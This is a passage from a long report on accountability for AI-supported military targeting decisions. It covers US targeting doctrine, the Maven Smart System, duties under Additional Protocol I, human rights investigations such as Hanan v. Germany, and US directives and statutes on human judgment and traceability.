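# Accountability for military decisions made with AI support: legal duties to explain, operator trust and shared responsibility

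## How AI enters a military decision, and what it means to answer for one

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to give people information, predictions or recommendations for decisions they formally make. Armed forces use these systems for logistics, intelligence, medical care and choosing what to attack. The operator is the person who works with the system's output, such as an intelligence analyst or a targeting officer. The commander is the person with the legal authority to approve or order the action. When an attack goes wrong, as when a strike hit a school in the town of Minab during the 2026 Iran war, people ask who decided and on what grounds. Those questions are harder to answer when software has shaped the decision.

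Military planners used computers long before machine learning. Older support tools follow fixed rules, such as a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and always give the same output for the same input. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) contrasts these with newer systems that extract patterns from large datasets, and whose path from input to output people often struggle to follow. Some of the newer systems organize and display data about the past, some forecast what is likely to happen, and some recommend a course of action, though one product may do all three. A system's function matters because a map with tanks marked on it leaves the operator more to work out than a ranked list of which tanks to bomb first. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) reports a similar point from Gregor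 Pavlin of the company Thales, who said at a conference panel that people further along the process can catch a mistake in object detection, but that much less of this human checking remains when a machine selects actions.

### From the commander's aims to the assessment of a strike

Ekelhof (2018) argued in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* that any analysis of human control over weapons should center on military targeting practice. US doctrine describes that practice in detail. In *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff divide it into six phases, which may overlap. To illustrate them, suppose intelligence points to a warehouse where an enemy may be storing rockets.

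The process begins with guidance from the commander of the joint force, who sets objectives, priorities and criteria for identifying targets, and decides who may validate those targets. Humans still choose the purpose of the campaign, but software can simulate scenarios at this stage or predict how an adversary might respond. Nadibaidze and colleagues found few public details of such strategic uses as of September 2024.

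In the second phase, target development, analysts study the enemy as a set of connected systems. They ask what the warehouse contributes to the rocket force, how quickly the enemy could replace it and how vulnerable it is, and they record the answers in an electronic target folder. AI can detect vehicles in drone video, merge satellite images with intercepted communications, and rank possible targets. An analyst still has to judge what the building is for. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate from Ekelhof's article that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 percent of targeting. Staff well below the commander therefore develop much of what the commander approves, and software now does part of this work.

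Target development also includes vetting, in which intelligence agencies review whether the target is what the folder describes. Under the 2018 doctrine this check is optional, and the Joint Chiefs reserve it for targets that carry a high risk of mischaracterization or may have both civilian and military uses, because vetting every target would overload the agencies. The commander may proceed despite an agency's doubts, and the Joint Chiefs state that vetting exists to clarify risk, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike." A commander who relies on an agency's advice is still responsible for the risk, and by the same logic this also applies to a commander who relies on a program's advice.

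During validation, a board or similar body checks each candidate target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders on when and how it may use force. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises, but the joint force commander bears ultimate responsibility for validation. A separate no-strike list holds protected places such as hospitals and schools. Software can display that list on a map, but it won't show protected places that nobody has added to the list. Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross told a panel, as Woodcock reports, that an algorithm's output is only ever a "technical proxy" in support of a legal judgment. A program may recognize the shape of a tank, but whether anyone may lawfully attack that tank at that moment depends on context, including whether civilians are nearby.

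Planners then match weapons to the target, which the military calls weaponeering, and certified staff estimate the harm to surrounding civilians. AI can propose a weapon by weighing location, the weapon's effectiveness and expected civilian damage. The Joint Chiefs caution that an estimate for one set of conditions may not apply to another, and that small variations can matter. For example, a night shift in the building next to the warehouse could change the estimate.

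The commander then decides whether to approve the target and assigns forces. Software can carry the request up the chain of command, but a person gives the order. The units that will carry out the strike then plan their mission. Doctrine gives their planners access to details of the target and to the nominating staff's reasoning about how striking it would produce the desired effect. Planners therefore already receive an explanation with the target, although it is about military usefulness. For targets that turn up too late for the full sequence, the Joint Chiefs describe a compressed process called dynamic targeting. The same general standards of diligence apply, but staff may know less about the target at the time of the strike.

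The last phase is combat assessment. It includes battle damage assessment, the staged review of what a weapon hit and what effect it had. Software can store these reviews and bring images to the analysts, who judge whether the strike worked and whether to recommend another.

Without AI, each of these stages needs human input. In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff treat the time this takes as the problem to solve. They want to automate some steps while matching human oversight to the level of risk the commander will accept. The level of oversight is then also a decision that a commander may have to answer for.

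### The Maven Smart System

The US military's main AI-supported platform for this work is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir developed and the government owns. It combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps, according to Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026). The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to find objects in drone footage that analysts had until then reviewed themselves. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe its display, where yellow boxes mark potential targets and blue boxes mark no-strike zones.

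Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, traces how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps refined the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Computer-vision algorithms highlight images for analysts to review. The software then moves the case from the analysts to the people who choose targets, on to the firing units, and back to analysts who examine the damage. Probasco reports that the corps matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, widely regarded as the most efficient in US history. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, compared with more than 2,000 staff for the Iraq cell.

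That comparison has become the standard illustration of what AI does for targeting, but it rests on a single finding. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) repeats it from Probasco. The two numbers may not count the same thing either, since one covers the members of a cell and the other seems to include the staff behind a cell. The comparison also concerns efficiency and does not show how often either group was right about what it had found. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that civilian harm in Somalia rose when the US introduced early military AI there, and found no evidence that the AI reduced harm. The timing does not establish that the software caused the rise, but the rise is a reason not to assume that faster targeting is more precise.

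Army leaders want to make decisions even faster. Probasco describes a goal of 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, where a decision can be to choose or dismiss a target. If a 20-person cell made all of these decisions, with one person on each, they would have an average of 72 seconds per decision.

Maven has spread beyond one corps. By March 2026 the US military used it in every combatant command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), and Bloomberg (2026) reported that Maven had also integrated Anthropic's AI model Claude. In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened Maven to all of its commands. Officials cited by Terrill say that the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day and that the military used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of the war. That is an average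 of about one target every three minutes, but staff may have prepared many of the targets long before the war, so the average does not measure how long anyone spent on each.

### Where support ends

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. With decision support, a person has to turn the software's output into action. Klaudia Klonowska, a legal researcher on the panel in Woodcock's report, distinguished the two by whether the software can link the processing of data to the use of force.

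The line is clear on paper, but a change in how a system is used can move it toward that line. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) quotes a former senior defense official who distinguished between a platform that generates targets for humans to review and one that the military does its targeting "off of", and called a move to the latter "a big deal." *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes the US as already using Maven to host, manage and "even automate" targeting workflows. Automating a workflow does not necessarily automate the decision to strike, but it does reduce the number of points at which a person handles the case.

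Formally involving a person also does little to guarantee good judgment. Davison warned of the human as a "rubber stamp," and Klonowska noted that it matters a great deal whether a user has one hour or five. In *Transcending weapon systems*, Klaus argues that decision support could have a bigger impact than autonomous weapons because it may shape commanders' decisions about using both those weapons and human soldiers.

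### Accountability and responsibility

Accountability means having to give reasons for a decision to someone who can judge those reasons and impose consequences. It has five parts: who answers, to whom, for what, by what standard, and with what consequence. Suppose the warehouse held food and the strike killed the workers inside. The commander might answer to a military court for approving the attack, under the law of war, and could face prison. The software's supplier might answer to the contracting office for a faulty detector, under the contract, and could lose money. Both are forms of accountability, but one doesn't replace the other. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a permanent budgeted program and promised in his memo "clear lines of accountability for performance," as Bloomberg reported. Accountability for a program's performance is different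 from accountability for the deaths in the warehouse.

Responsibility is the relation between a person or body and an outcome that makes praise, blame or liability fitting. The word covers several relations, and one can exist without the others. Causal responsibility belongs to whatever contributed to the result, which can include a program, a mislabeled image, the analyst who passed it on and the commander who approved the strike. Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves praise or blame, which depends on what that person knew, could have found out and was free to do. Legal responsibility exists where a rule attaches liability to a person, a company or a state. An analyst who had false data and two minutes to check it may have helped cause the deaths but deserve little blame and face no liability.

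A commander can also be held accountable without being found at fault, by giving a complete account that satisfies the court and then going free. It is more troubling when somebody is to blame but no one has the power to demand an answer. Klaus worries that as software takes on more of the thinking, commanders may become less able to assume full moral responsibility for their decisions. He argues this from the nature of military judgment and offers no measurements, so it is best read as a hypothesis.

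### Explaining an output and justifying a decision

The word "explanation" is also ambiguous. An explanation of a system's output describes why the program produced it. For example, the detector might have marked the warehouse because trucks outside it resembled rocket carriers in the training images. An explanation of a person's decision gives that person's reasons, and it justifies the decision if it shows that those reasons met the relevant standard. To justify the strike, the commander would have to say why the building appeared to be a lawful target, what the staff did to verify it, and why the expected civilian harm was acceptable. Even a flawless account of the detector would not provide these reasons. But a commander might justify a strike without understanding the detector if analysts had confirmed the target from independent sources.

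Different people need these accounts at different times. The operator needs to know why the system produced its output while there is still time to reject it. Jurriaan van Diggelen, a researcher on human-machine teams at the Dutch institute TNO, told the 2023 panel that users who cannot explain how a system reached its result may follow it blindly, but that too much information leaves them no time to consider it. He favored brief explanations. The commander needs some of the same information, plus the operator's reasons for passing the target on.

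An investigator who reviews the decision later needs both kinds of account. The investigator also needs traceability, which is the ability to reconstruct which data, model version, output and person led to the decision. Technical staff may have to interpret the output, and Klaus notes that the right recipient of an explanation could be the military user or the experts who maintain and train the system. A court mainly needs the justification, and considers how the program works when that affects whether it was reasonable to rely on it. A legislature has to judge the policy behind many such decisions. Victims and their families are also owed reasons, but have the least access to them. Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn, even about how the program is managed. When DefenseScoop asked about the transfer of Maven between agencies, a Pentagon official declined to comment, citing operations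 security.

Explanations also affect trust, meaning an operator's willingness to rely on a system's output. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the case at hand. Operators can trust too much, relying on an output more than its accuracy warrants (automation bias), or too little, rejecting an output they would have been right to follow (algorithm aversion). Van Diggelen compared calibrating trust to taking on a new employee, who earns more autonomy by doing assignments well.

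Soldiers who worked with Maven gave Probasco an example of calibration that also improved the system. They noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather shifted, told the developers, and worked with them to improve it across different conditions. Seeing where the algorithm failed helped them do this, and they needed no legal justification and probably no theory of how the model worked. A court judging the warehouse strike would need different information, and an operator with 72 seconds could use very little of either kind. Can one explanation make a decision answerable in law, give operators the right degree of trust, and show engineers what to repair?

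## What international law requires an attacker to verify, justify and investigate

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, sets conditions for attacking that a commander can meet only by having certain reasons beforehand. It contains no general duty to explain an attack to the public. An AI system's output can be part of the commander's reasons, but how much it can contribute depends on the duty.

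The fullest statement of the duties is Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions and applies mainly to wars between states. According to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified it by June 2025. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. Customary international law, the rules that states generally follow because they regard them as obligatory, still binds all three. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, maintains a study that counts most of the Protocol's rules on attacks as custom. The US has disputed parts of that study, so the study alone does not settle which rules the US accepts.

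| Duty in the Protocol | What the attacker must be able to show | Status for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction (Articles 48, 51, 52) | The person or object was a lawful target | Binding as custom |
| Presumption of civilian status in case of doubt (Articles 50(1), 52(3)) | Evidence removed the doubt | Disputed as custom, though the Pentagon added a similar presumption to its law of war manual in 2023 |
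| Proportionality (Articles 51(5)(b), 57) | Expected civilian harm was not excessive compared with the expected advantage | Binding as custom |
| Precautions (Article 57) | Staff did what was feasible to verify the target and reduce harm | Binding as custom in substance, though not in every detail |
| Legal advice (Article 82) | Commanders could consult a lawyer | Custom according to the ICRC; US forces have lawyers under their own rules |
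| Commanders' duties (Article 87) | Commanders acted to prevent and report violations | The underlying principle of command responsibility binds as custom |
| Weapons review (Article 36) | Someone checked the weapon's legality before the force adopted it | Disputed as custom; the US reviews weapons under its own rules |

### Verifying the target

Attackers may direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object such as the warehouse qualifies only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A warehouse holding rockets would normally meet both conditions. If the enemy moved the rockets out last week and has no plans to bring more, the warehouse may meet neither, even if a detector labeled last week's images accurately.

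Under Article 52(3), an attacker who is unsure whether a school, a house, a place of worship or another normally civilian object is helping the enemy's military action must presume that it is not. The attacker therefore needs positive evidence of military use, and a lack of evidence that pupils are present is not enough. Article 50(1) has a similar rule for people. Neither article sets a numerical threshold for doubt. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that it would apply the rule on people only where substantial doubt remained after the commander had assessed the available information.

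The presumption of civilian use in Article 52(3), like a no-strike list, protects a school only if somebody knows that the building is a school. If an old database lists it as a barracks, software that draws on the database may display it that way with no sign of doubt, and nothing prompts the analyst to apply the presumption. Protection then depends on the duty to verify in Article 57(2)(a)(i), which requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. States commonly read "feasible" as practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. An hour of drone surveillance may be feasible before a planned strike on a warehouse but impossible when troops are under fire.

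The phrase "those who plan or decide" in Article 57 covers planning staff as well as the commander, although it is less clear whether it covers an analyst who only labels images. Article 57(1) requires constant care to spare civilians throughout military operations, so it plausibly applies to building and updating a target list months before any attack. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. A platform that stops updating the evidence after approval would make that duty harder to fulfill.

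Article 57(3) requires attackers who can choose between several objectives with a similar military advantage to choose the one whose attack they expect to endanger civilians least. Suppose software ranks three bridges by how much destroying each would delay an enemy column, and the delays are nearly equal. The commander can't obey the rule from this ranking alone, because it doesn't show that the top-ranked bridge leads to a market. The law therefore calls for an explanation that compares the chosen target with the alternatives.

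### Weighing civilian harm

Even a strike on a military target is unlawful if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated" (Article 51(5)(b)). Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so a commander does not break the rule merely because more civilians died than anyone could have expected. An attack that looked excessive beforehand also remains unlawful if the building turns out to be empty.

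The Protocol has no formula for "excessive," and one is hard to imagine because the rule compares deaths with military gain. Software can supply estimates for the comparison, but it is more doubtful that it can make the comparison itself. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the ICRC's observations on a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, says that humans must make such legal determinations and cannot transfer responsibility for them to a program. This is an interpretation, since the Protocol does not mention computers, but it is a natural one because the treaty places its duties on people and states. The ICRC acknowledges that commanders may still use computer analysis.

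An estimate can also leave out what the commander most needs to know. Suppose a program predicts 12 civilian deaths at the warehouse. That could be the average of a 70 percent chance that nobody is inside and a 30 percent chance that a night shift of 40 people is. A commander who sees only the average might judge it acceptable and approve the strike, whereas one who sees both possibilities would ask when the shift ends. A short explanation of the output therefore changes what the attacker is legally obliged to do, because Article 57(2)(a)(ii) requires feasible precautions in choosing the means and methods of attack, and waiting until morning could be one.

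### Lawyers, commanders and weapons reviews

The remaining duties fall on the organization behind the decision. Article 82 requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders "when necessary," but it does not require a lawyer to approve each strike. The quality of the advice also depends on the facts the adviser receives. A lawyer who sees only a target's coordinates and a confidence score can say little about whether the staff did everything feasible to verify the target.

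Under Article 87, states must require commanders to prevent breaches of the law, to suppress them where necessary and to report them. Commanders must also, in keeping with their level of responsibility, make sure that their subordinates know their obligations. These duties cover the people who use software, since software is not a subordinate and cannot itself breach the law. If a commander learns that analysts are passing on a detector's results without the checks that Article 57 requires, the commander must step in. Separate rules on command responsibility, which consider what the commander knew, determine whether failing to do so is a crime.

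Article 36 applies much earlier, when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets is a means or method of warfare. There is a good case for including it, since a program that chooses which buildings people consider attacking can affect civilians as much as a change in a missile's warhead. A review would need evidence of how the system performs in the conditions where the force will use it, and an update to the model could make that evidence out of date. Article 36 gives states a reason to test a system but does not oblige them to publish the review, so it gives outsiders no way to see the results.

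### The reasonable commander

Courts judge an attack on the information available at the time. An early example is the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops destroyed towns in northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet advance that never came. In 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge (though not on others) because, given the situation as it appeared to him, he could honestly have concluded that the destruction was necessary.

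Later law requires more of an attacker than honesty. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tested proportionality by what "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator", making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected. Lawyers call this the reasonable commander standard. States have described the commander's task in similar terms. For example, the UK's 1998 declaration refers to information from all sources "reasonably available to them at the relevant time."

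This standard can excuse people who relied on wrong information from others. In May 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The intended target was a Yugoslav arms agency, but the CIA had misidentified the building, and the databases used to check for such errors still listed the embassy at its old address. A committee that advised the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor concluded in 2000 that neither the aircrew nor senior leaders should bear criminal responsibility, since officials of another agency had given them the wrong information. The US paid China $28 million for the damage to the building, and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. No AI was involved, but the case shows how a chain of decisions can produce an unlawful result even when many of the people involved acted reasonably on the information they had.

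A reasonable commander would want to know, among other things, how old the data behind an AI output are. The date on a screen may be the date when the program ran, while the image or database entry behind it is years older. An assessment of the warehouse that relies on ten-year-old records is weak evidence of what the building holds now, even if the program produced it this morning. A commander doesn't need to understand neural networks to ask for the date of each source, and for a planned strike there is probably no good excuse for not asking.

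The commander also needs to know how the system was tested and whether the tests resemble the present case. Suppose a detector finds 90 percent of rocket carriers in testing and wrongly marks 5 percent of ordinary trucks. About 95 percent of its alerts will be correct on a road where half of the trucks are rocket carriers, but only about 49 percent will be correct where one truck in twenty is. A commander who relies on those alerts knowing only that the system "is 90 percent accurate" could therefore be wrong about half the time. The ICRC gives the example of a system that assigns 85 percent confidence to a vehicle being an enemy tank and recommends artillery. Before relying on that number, someone has to know whether vehicles scored at 85 percent really are tanks 85 percent of the time in this area.

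Testing also has limits specific to war, because an enemy has every reason to use decoys and disguise, which can quickly make training data obsolete. The ICRC warns that machine learning can fail in ways that testers could not have anticipated. A good test record therefore justifies some trust, but it can't replace checking the specific case.

The need for further checks depends on what is at stake and how much time there is. Warning signs include conflicting sources, an unfamiliar environment, and a building that is close to homes or looks like a school. The ICRC considers that relying solely on one system's output for a legal assessment, such as whether an object is a military objective, is unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess the available information. It recommends that users be able to check the output against another source and have enough time to deliberate. It notes that US Army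 guidance on preventing civilian casualties includes "tactical patience," or slowing down, as a way to reduce them. Two outputs are not independent if they come from the same images, and a second program that reads the same outdated database will often confirm the first program's mistake.

AI may even raise the standard. If a platform already held a recent picture of children in the yard, that picture was available in a way it would not have been in 1999. A court would still have to decide whether it was *reasonably* available to a commander who had thousands of pictures and a few minutes. The more a force claims that its software can find what matters in that much data, the weaker the excuse that the commander could not review it all. I know of no judgment that applies the standard to AI outputs, so these are inferences from older cases.

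### Relying on a system that nobody can inspect

Some lawyers doubt that an opaque system can support a lawful decision. *Algorithmic fog of war* finds no rule of humanitarian law that regulates opaque AI directly, but argues that using a fully opaque system could violate the law because several duties depend on foreseeing and explaining what a system does. The article is mainly about physical weapon systems and excludes purely digital decision support. Applied to proportionality, its argument would be that the commander must form an expectation about civilian harm and needs grounds for it. A program's prediction of 12 deaths does not provide those grounds if nobody can tell why the program predicts that number, or when its predictions fail.

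One reply is that commanders have always relied on sources they could not inspect, including informants they have never met, foreign intelligence whose origin they may not know, and analysts whose thinking they can't observe. The law requires their reliance to be reasonable, and people can reasonably rely on a thermometer without knowing how it works.

In September 2009, the German colonel Georg Klein ordered an airstrike on two fuel tankers that Taliban fighters had seized near Kunduz in Afghanistan. Aircraft video showed people around the tankers but not who they were. Klein relied on an informant. His staff contacted the informant repeatedly through an intermediary, and the informant kept saying that only insurgents were present. The American pilots suggested a low pass to scatter the crowd, but Klein declined. The strike killed dozens of people, many of them civilians. Asking the same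 informant again had added reassurance but no evidence, and running the same model twice on the same image would do the same.

The reply refutes the claim that opacity alone makes a system unusable. Developers can test a detector on thousands of known cases, which nobody can do with an informant, and a good record in similar conditions gives a commander grounds to believe its output. But an informant, unlike an opaque system, can answer questions about how they know something. A flaw in a widely used model can also recur across a whole campaign, which a flaw in one informant's account usually doesn't.

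The usefulness of an opaque program also depends on what its output is about. Such a program may help to establish a fact, such as the presence of a truck, if its test record is relevant and other evidence agrees. It is much less useful for concluding that the expected deaths are "not excessive", because the commander must make that judgment and would have no reasons to give for it. So the argument against opacity is strongest where a system recommends a strike and the staff have neither relevant tests nor independent evidence.

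### Investigating a suspected violation

Commanders' duties under Article 87 continue after a strike. If they learn that their subordinates have committed a breach, they must report it and, where appropriate, start disciplinary or criminal proceedings. States must repress grave breaches, which the Protocol regards as war crimes, and suppress all other breaches. The ICRC's study treats a state's duty to investigate suspected war crimes by its own forces as customary law, which also binds states that are not party to the Protocol.

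These rules do not fully address honest mistakes made with faulty software. The grave breaches most relevant to targeting require a wilful act, and a commander who believed a wrong output will often lack the necessary intent. A criminal investigator can then close the case without finding out why the output was wrong. Article 86 still requires states to suppress lesser breaches, and under Article 91 a state that violates the Protocol is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and may owe compensation. But the Protocol does not set out a procedure for examining a model or its data, or require anyone to keep the records needed to do so.

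Article 90 creates an international fact-finding commission. It can investigate an alleged grave breach without fresh consent only if both states have already accepted its competence. It may publish its findings only if all parties to the conflict ask it to. Victims have no right to start an inquiry.

Human rights law gives families a stronger position where it applies. Under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life, states must effectively investigate deaths caused by their agents. The investigation must be independent, prompt and capable of establishing what happened and who was responsible. It must also allow some public scrutiny and involve the next of kin as far as their interests require. Families do not first have to show that a war crime probably took place.

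Abdul Hanan, who lost two sons in the Kunduz strike, used this right to challenge Germany's investigation. German prosecutors had closed the case in 2010 because they concluded that Klein had believed no civilians were present. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held that Germany had to investigate even though the deaths occurred in Afghanistan, partly because humanitarian law already required it to and Germany had kept exclusive criminal jurisdiction over its troops there. The Court unanimously found the investigation adequate. It accepted that the central issue was what Klein had known and believed, and it gave weight to radio recordings and thermal images from the aircraft, which supported his account.

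The case did not involve AI support, but the same reasoning applies to it. If a program had taken the informant's place, investigators would have needed a record of what it showed Klein, including any warnings, to check his account against anything other than his memory. However, the Court can find an investigation adequate even if it leaves open whether the source deserved to be believed, because the prosecutors were deciding whether Klein was guilty.

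How far human rights law applies to combat abroad is still disputed. In *Georgia v. Russia (II)*, decided a few weeks before *Hanan*, the Court held that the Convention's main protections did not cover the active phase of the 2008 war, although a duty to investigate could remain. In July 2025, in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, it took a broader view of Russia's jurisdiction over its attacks in Ukraine. The US is not a party to the Convention and has long maintained that its main global counterpart, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, does not apply outside US territory.

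### What AI law leaves out

No treaty expressly requires an attacker to explain an algorithm. In civilian life, Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects them, as when a bank uses one to assess their credit. But Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private company. The Act can still apply when a police force uses the same software for ordinary law enforcement.

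The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law has a similar gap. It requires its parties to make remedies available for human rights violations resulting from AI, but Article 3(4) excludes matters of national defense. A person refused a loan may therefore have a clearer right to learn what an algorithm contributed than the family of someone killed in a strike. The exclusions leave duties under humanitarian law and human rights law in place, but the new rules on documenting and explaining AI mostly don't apply to armed forces.

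### Political commitments and the UN in 2026

States have partly filled this gap with non-binding texts. The US launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024. Endorsing states commit to training personnel to understand a system's limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. They also commit to testing systems throughout their life cycles and to using methods, data sources and documentation that their own defense personnel can audit. These commitments come closer to traceability than anything in the Protocol, but they give courts and victims no right to see the results.

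South Korea and the Netherlands have led a series of UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI. The first, *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024), affirms that international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, applies to the matters it governs throughout the life cycle of military AI. That supports applying existing duties to the design and testing of a system as well as to its use in a strike, but the resolution does not create new duties. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* records that 165 states voted for the draft in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and only North Korea and Russia voted against it.

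The UN secretary-general published a first report on military AI in 2025, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. That December, the General Assembly adopted a second resolution by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United Nations lists the opponents as the US, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The US, which had supported the 2024 text, said the new one risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" toward global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The resolution's main practical step was a modest call for informal exchanges among states in 2026, after which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs was to give the First Committee a factual summary.

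Governments and nongovernmental organizations held that meeting in Geneva on June 15–17, 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as the first of its kind under UN auspices. In the autumn, the Korean–Dutch resolution passed for a third year, according to the South Korean government's report *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026). The report dates from about the start of November, so it probably refers to the First Committee's vote, which comes before the full Assembly's.

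Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons continued in November 2026. Opposition from major arms producers, including the US and Russia, led to a weaker agreement that left open whether any future measures would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A binding treaty on those weapons might still not cover a system like Maven if a person formally approves each strike.

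## National laws and directives on human judgment and traceability

Article 57 of the Protocol requires attackers to verify a target, but each state must decide who keeps the log and who reads it. National rules can assign those tasks to particular officials. A statute binds a defense ministry until the legislature changes it. An internal directive binds the ministry's staff, but the minister can rewrite it. A statement of principle sets goals for staff, usually with no consequence for missing them. The main US rule on human judgment over the use of force is a directive, and the broadest US rule on traceable AI is a principle. In 2026, members of Congress tried to put parts of both into statute.

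### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. It does not require a person to approve each shot. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) cite Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, which advises lawmakers, as explaining that a person may assess the area and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates on its own.

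Under the directive, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. A similar group has to approve it again before forces use it. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for an urgent military need. Designers must also give trained operators an interface they can readily understand. These rules concern the design and approval of weapons, but the directive contains little about recording why a commander chose a particular target.

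Most decision support falls outside the directive's definitions. The directive covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, although their software may point out or rank possible targets. It therefore covers a missile launcher whose software highlights a truck that the crew then fires at. If Maven highlights the same truck and an analyst sends the coordinates to an artillery unit, the directive doesn't cover Maven, because Maven by itself is not a weapon. The software's suggestion and the human choice are the same in both cases. A platform that sends targets straight to a weapon would be harder to classify.

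*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the definitions because people cannot agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. A better definition would help settle such disagreements, but it would still leave out software that nobody regards as a weapon.

### The 2020 principle of traceability

In February 2020, Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted five ethical principles for the Pentagon's AI. They apply to AI in general, so they cover Maven. One is that AI should be traceable, meaning that relevant staff should have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology and of how developers built it, with "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation."

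This is narrower than traceability of a decision. Documents that meet the principle could show which images a developer used to train the warehouse detector, but not necessarily which version was running that night, what it displayed or whether the analyst opened the image behind the alert. Investigators would need a log of the decision to establish these details, and the principle does not clearly require one.

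The principle also carries no penalty, and other instructions can outweigh it. In a January 2026 AI strategy memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He also told the department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang takes this to imply that the department would reassess earlier restraints. An official who must choose between meeting a deadline and completing the documentation could reasonably conclude that the secretary cares more about the deadline.

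### US statutes on civilian harm

Congress has imposed firmer duties on the Pentagon when civilians die. Section 1057 of the defense act for fiscal 2018 requires an annual report on military operations that caused civilian casualties or that the department reasonably suspects of causing them. The report must give the date and place of each operation and estimate the casualties. The department must publish an unclassified version unless the secretary certifies that doing so would threaten national security. Congress originally set the requirement to expire after five years, so it lasts only as long as Congress extends it.

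Section 936 of the US National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2019 assigns civilian-casualty policy to a senior civilian official. The policy must include uniform standards for recording strikes and investigating allegations, and a way for the public to submit allegations online. The fiscal 2020 act lets the Defense Department pay a total of up to $3 million a year to civilians whom its forces have harmed, without admitting fault, so a family can receive money without an explanation.

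These laws apply to the warehouse strike whether or not AI contributed to it, so they are hard to avoid by relabeling a system. But they don't specifically require anyone to record what a program recommended. The annual report could list the strike and the number of dead without mentioning the detector.

A statute also needs people to carry it out. Congress established a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in the fiscal 2023 act to help forces learn from civilian harm, but the Pentagon has since made deep cuts to its civilian-harm staff.

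### What the fiscal 2026 act added

Congress usually regulates the military through the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual law that sets defense policy and recommends spending. Because Congress has passed one every year since 1961, lawmakers use it to pass proposals that might fail on their own.

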